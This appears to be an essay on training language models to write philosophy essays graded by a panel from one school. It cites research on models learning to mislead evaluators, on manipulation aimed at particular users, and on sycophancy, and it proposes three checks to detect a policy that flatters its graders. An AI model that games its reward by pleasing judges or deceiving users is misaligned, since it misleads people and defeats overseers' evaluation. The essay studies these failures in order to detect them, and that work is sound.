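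The re-analysts repeated only one of the experiments and didn't rerun the human evaluations. They also accepted that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original researchers replied that truncation is common in practice, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to read a long source. So the original result is poor evidence about well-run training, but it shows what can happen when a judge lacks the information it needs. This could happen to a judge of philosophy if, for example, it had to assess an essay's account of Kant without knowing what Kant wrote.

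The re-analysts also distinguish between feedback from annotators, who are paid to assess answers, and feedback from users, who may reward what they enjoy. The evidence of harm is stronger for user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that training on simulated users' feedback can produce harmful behaviour targeted at particular users. Philosophers who grade essays are annotators, but they may grade more like users when they enjoy an essay's attack on a rival school.

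### From voters to philosophers

Voters and donors in these experiments reported their beliefs or gave money, but nobody asked them to grade an argument. A philosopher can find an essay's conclusion absurd and still give it a good mark. Philosophers also have time to reread an essay, while a chatbot's next message arrives within a second. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with chatbots were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so results from conversations probably overstate how persuasive an essay can be.

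Training in philosophy doesn't remove the problem, though. In Tobia's experiment, theists who had studied philosophy or theology seemed to let their belief affect even their judgments of validity, which anyone with that training should be able to check from the text alone.

None of these experiments trained a model on grades from a panel drawn from a single philosophical school, and such a panel could be easier or harder to fool than a mixed one. A consequentialist panel may let a shared assumption pass because no member has reason to question it. But consequentialists know the usual mistakes in consequentialist arguments, such as crediting a policy with benefits that would have happened anyway, so they may be quicker than Kantians to recognise an imitation of a good argument.

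I would be more concerned about an automated judge that only imitates consequentialists. Ghate and colleagues found that models asked to predict a reader's preferences often gave more weight to the reader's taste in style than to the reader's values. A judge with that weakness would rate an essay that merely sounds consequentialist higher than real consequentialists would, and over thousands of attempts the policy could learn to write such essays.

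### Arguing to a school's standards

Writing for one philosophical school is not in itself a fault, because an argument gives readers a reason to change their minds only if it starts from premises they accept. Suppose a Kantian argues to a panel of consequentialists that they should refuse to lie even when a lie seems likely to do good, because people overestimate the benefits of their own lies and each discovered lie weakens trust. This is a good way to persuade them, because it uses the panel's own standards throughout to support a conclusion that many on the panel would resist.

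*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction for personal advice, where a model should take account of how users see themselves but still offer constructive guidance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise note that agreement is often appropriate, for example when the user is right. They decide which agreement is inappropriate partly by labelling the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. If a philosophical thesis is disputed, we can't tell from the label "contested" whether a writer reached their conclusion about it honestly.

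The difference between argument and persuasion appears when a school's standards lead to a conclusion its members dislike. Researchers could give the policy evidence that a kidney market would reduce the total number of transplants because so many unpaid donors would stop giving. A policy that argues from consequentialist standards should then become less favourable to the market, while one that has learned what consequentialists like to hear may defend it as before. Style alone won't distinguish them, since the policy in the DeepMind experiment could argue within any assigned framework in much the same confident manner.

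### Three checks

Researchers could start by checking whether grades from outside the target school also improve. Suppose training raises the consequentialists' average grade for essays defending a kidney market from 7 to 8.5. If the Kantians' average for the same thesis rises from 4 to 5, the arguments have probably improved. If it stays at 4, the policy may have learned only to please consequentialists. The change in the Kantians' average matters more than its level, because they may mark down essays they disagree with both before and after training. The thesis has to be the same before and after, or the Kantians' average could fall just because the policy defends consequentialist conclusions more often.

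If outside grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, such a comparison would need about 140 essays from each version of the policy for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point improvement. Outside graders can also be persuaded by bad arguments. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of 49 subgroups of listeners, so a technique that persuades one philosophical school may well persuade its rivals.

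Expert objections would help with that problem. Experts from inside and outside the school could each write their best objection to an essay, and new graders could then judge how much of the argument still holds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of counterarguments, and here the experts would supply them. The graders could score each objection on the strength scale Cooper and colleagues wrote for critiques. An essay with fifteen weak arguments should do badly if the experts can choose which to attack and the graders count how many of the important ones fail.

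The last check is whether the essay describes rival views accurately. A consequentialist panel may not notice a caricature of Kant, so training a policy only on that panel's grades would do little to discourage one. Kantians could read only the passage about Kantian ethics, with the essay's thesis hidden, and say whether they would accept it as a statement of their view and of the best case for it. Hiding the thesis should remove most of the disagreement penalty, and Kantians should find it easier to agree with each other on this narrow question than on a grade for the whole essay.

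The table lists the results I predict for different kinds of essay, since nobody appears to have run these checks together on a policy trained for one school.

| Essay | Grades from outside the school | After expert objections | Account of rival views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues well from the school's premises | Rise | Most of the case survives | Accurate |
| Flatters the school | Stay flat or fall | Little survives | Often a caricature |
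| Piles up weak arguments | May rise | Little survives | Varies |
| Makes only vague claims | May rise | Hard to attack | Varies |
| Surveys positions without a verdict | May rise | Little to attack | Accurate |

Vague essays and surveys can do well on these checks, so researchers would first have to confirm that an essay defends a definite thesis. Developers might also want to add the checks to the reward. That could improve the essays, but training would then also reward the policy for pleasing the outside graders, for instance by using the phrases Kantians look for in an account of their view. A fair test would need outside graders and objectors whose judgments were not used in training.
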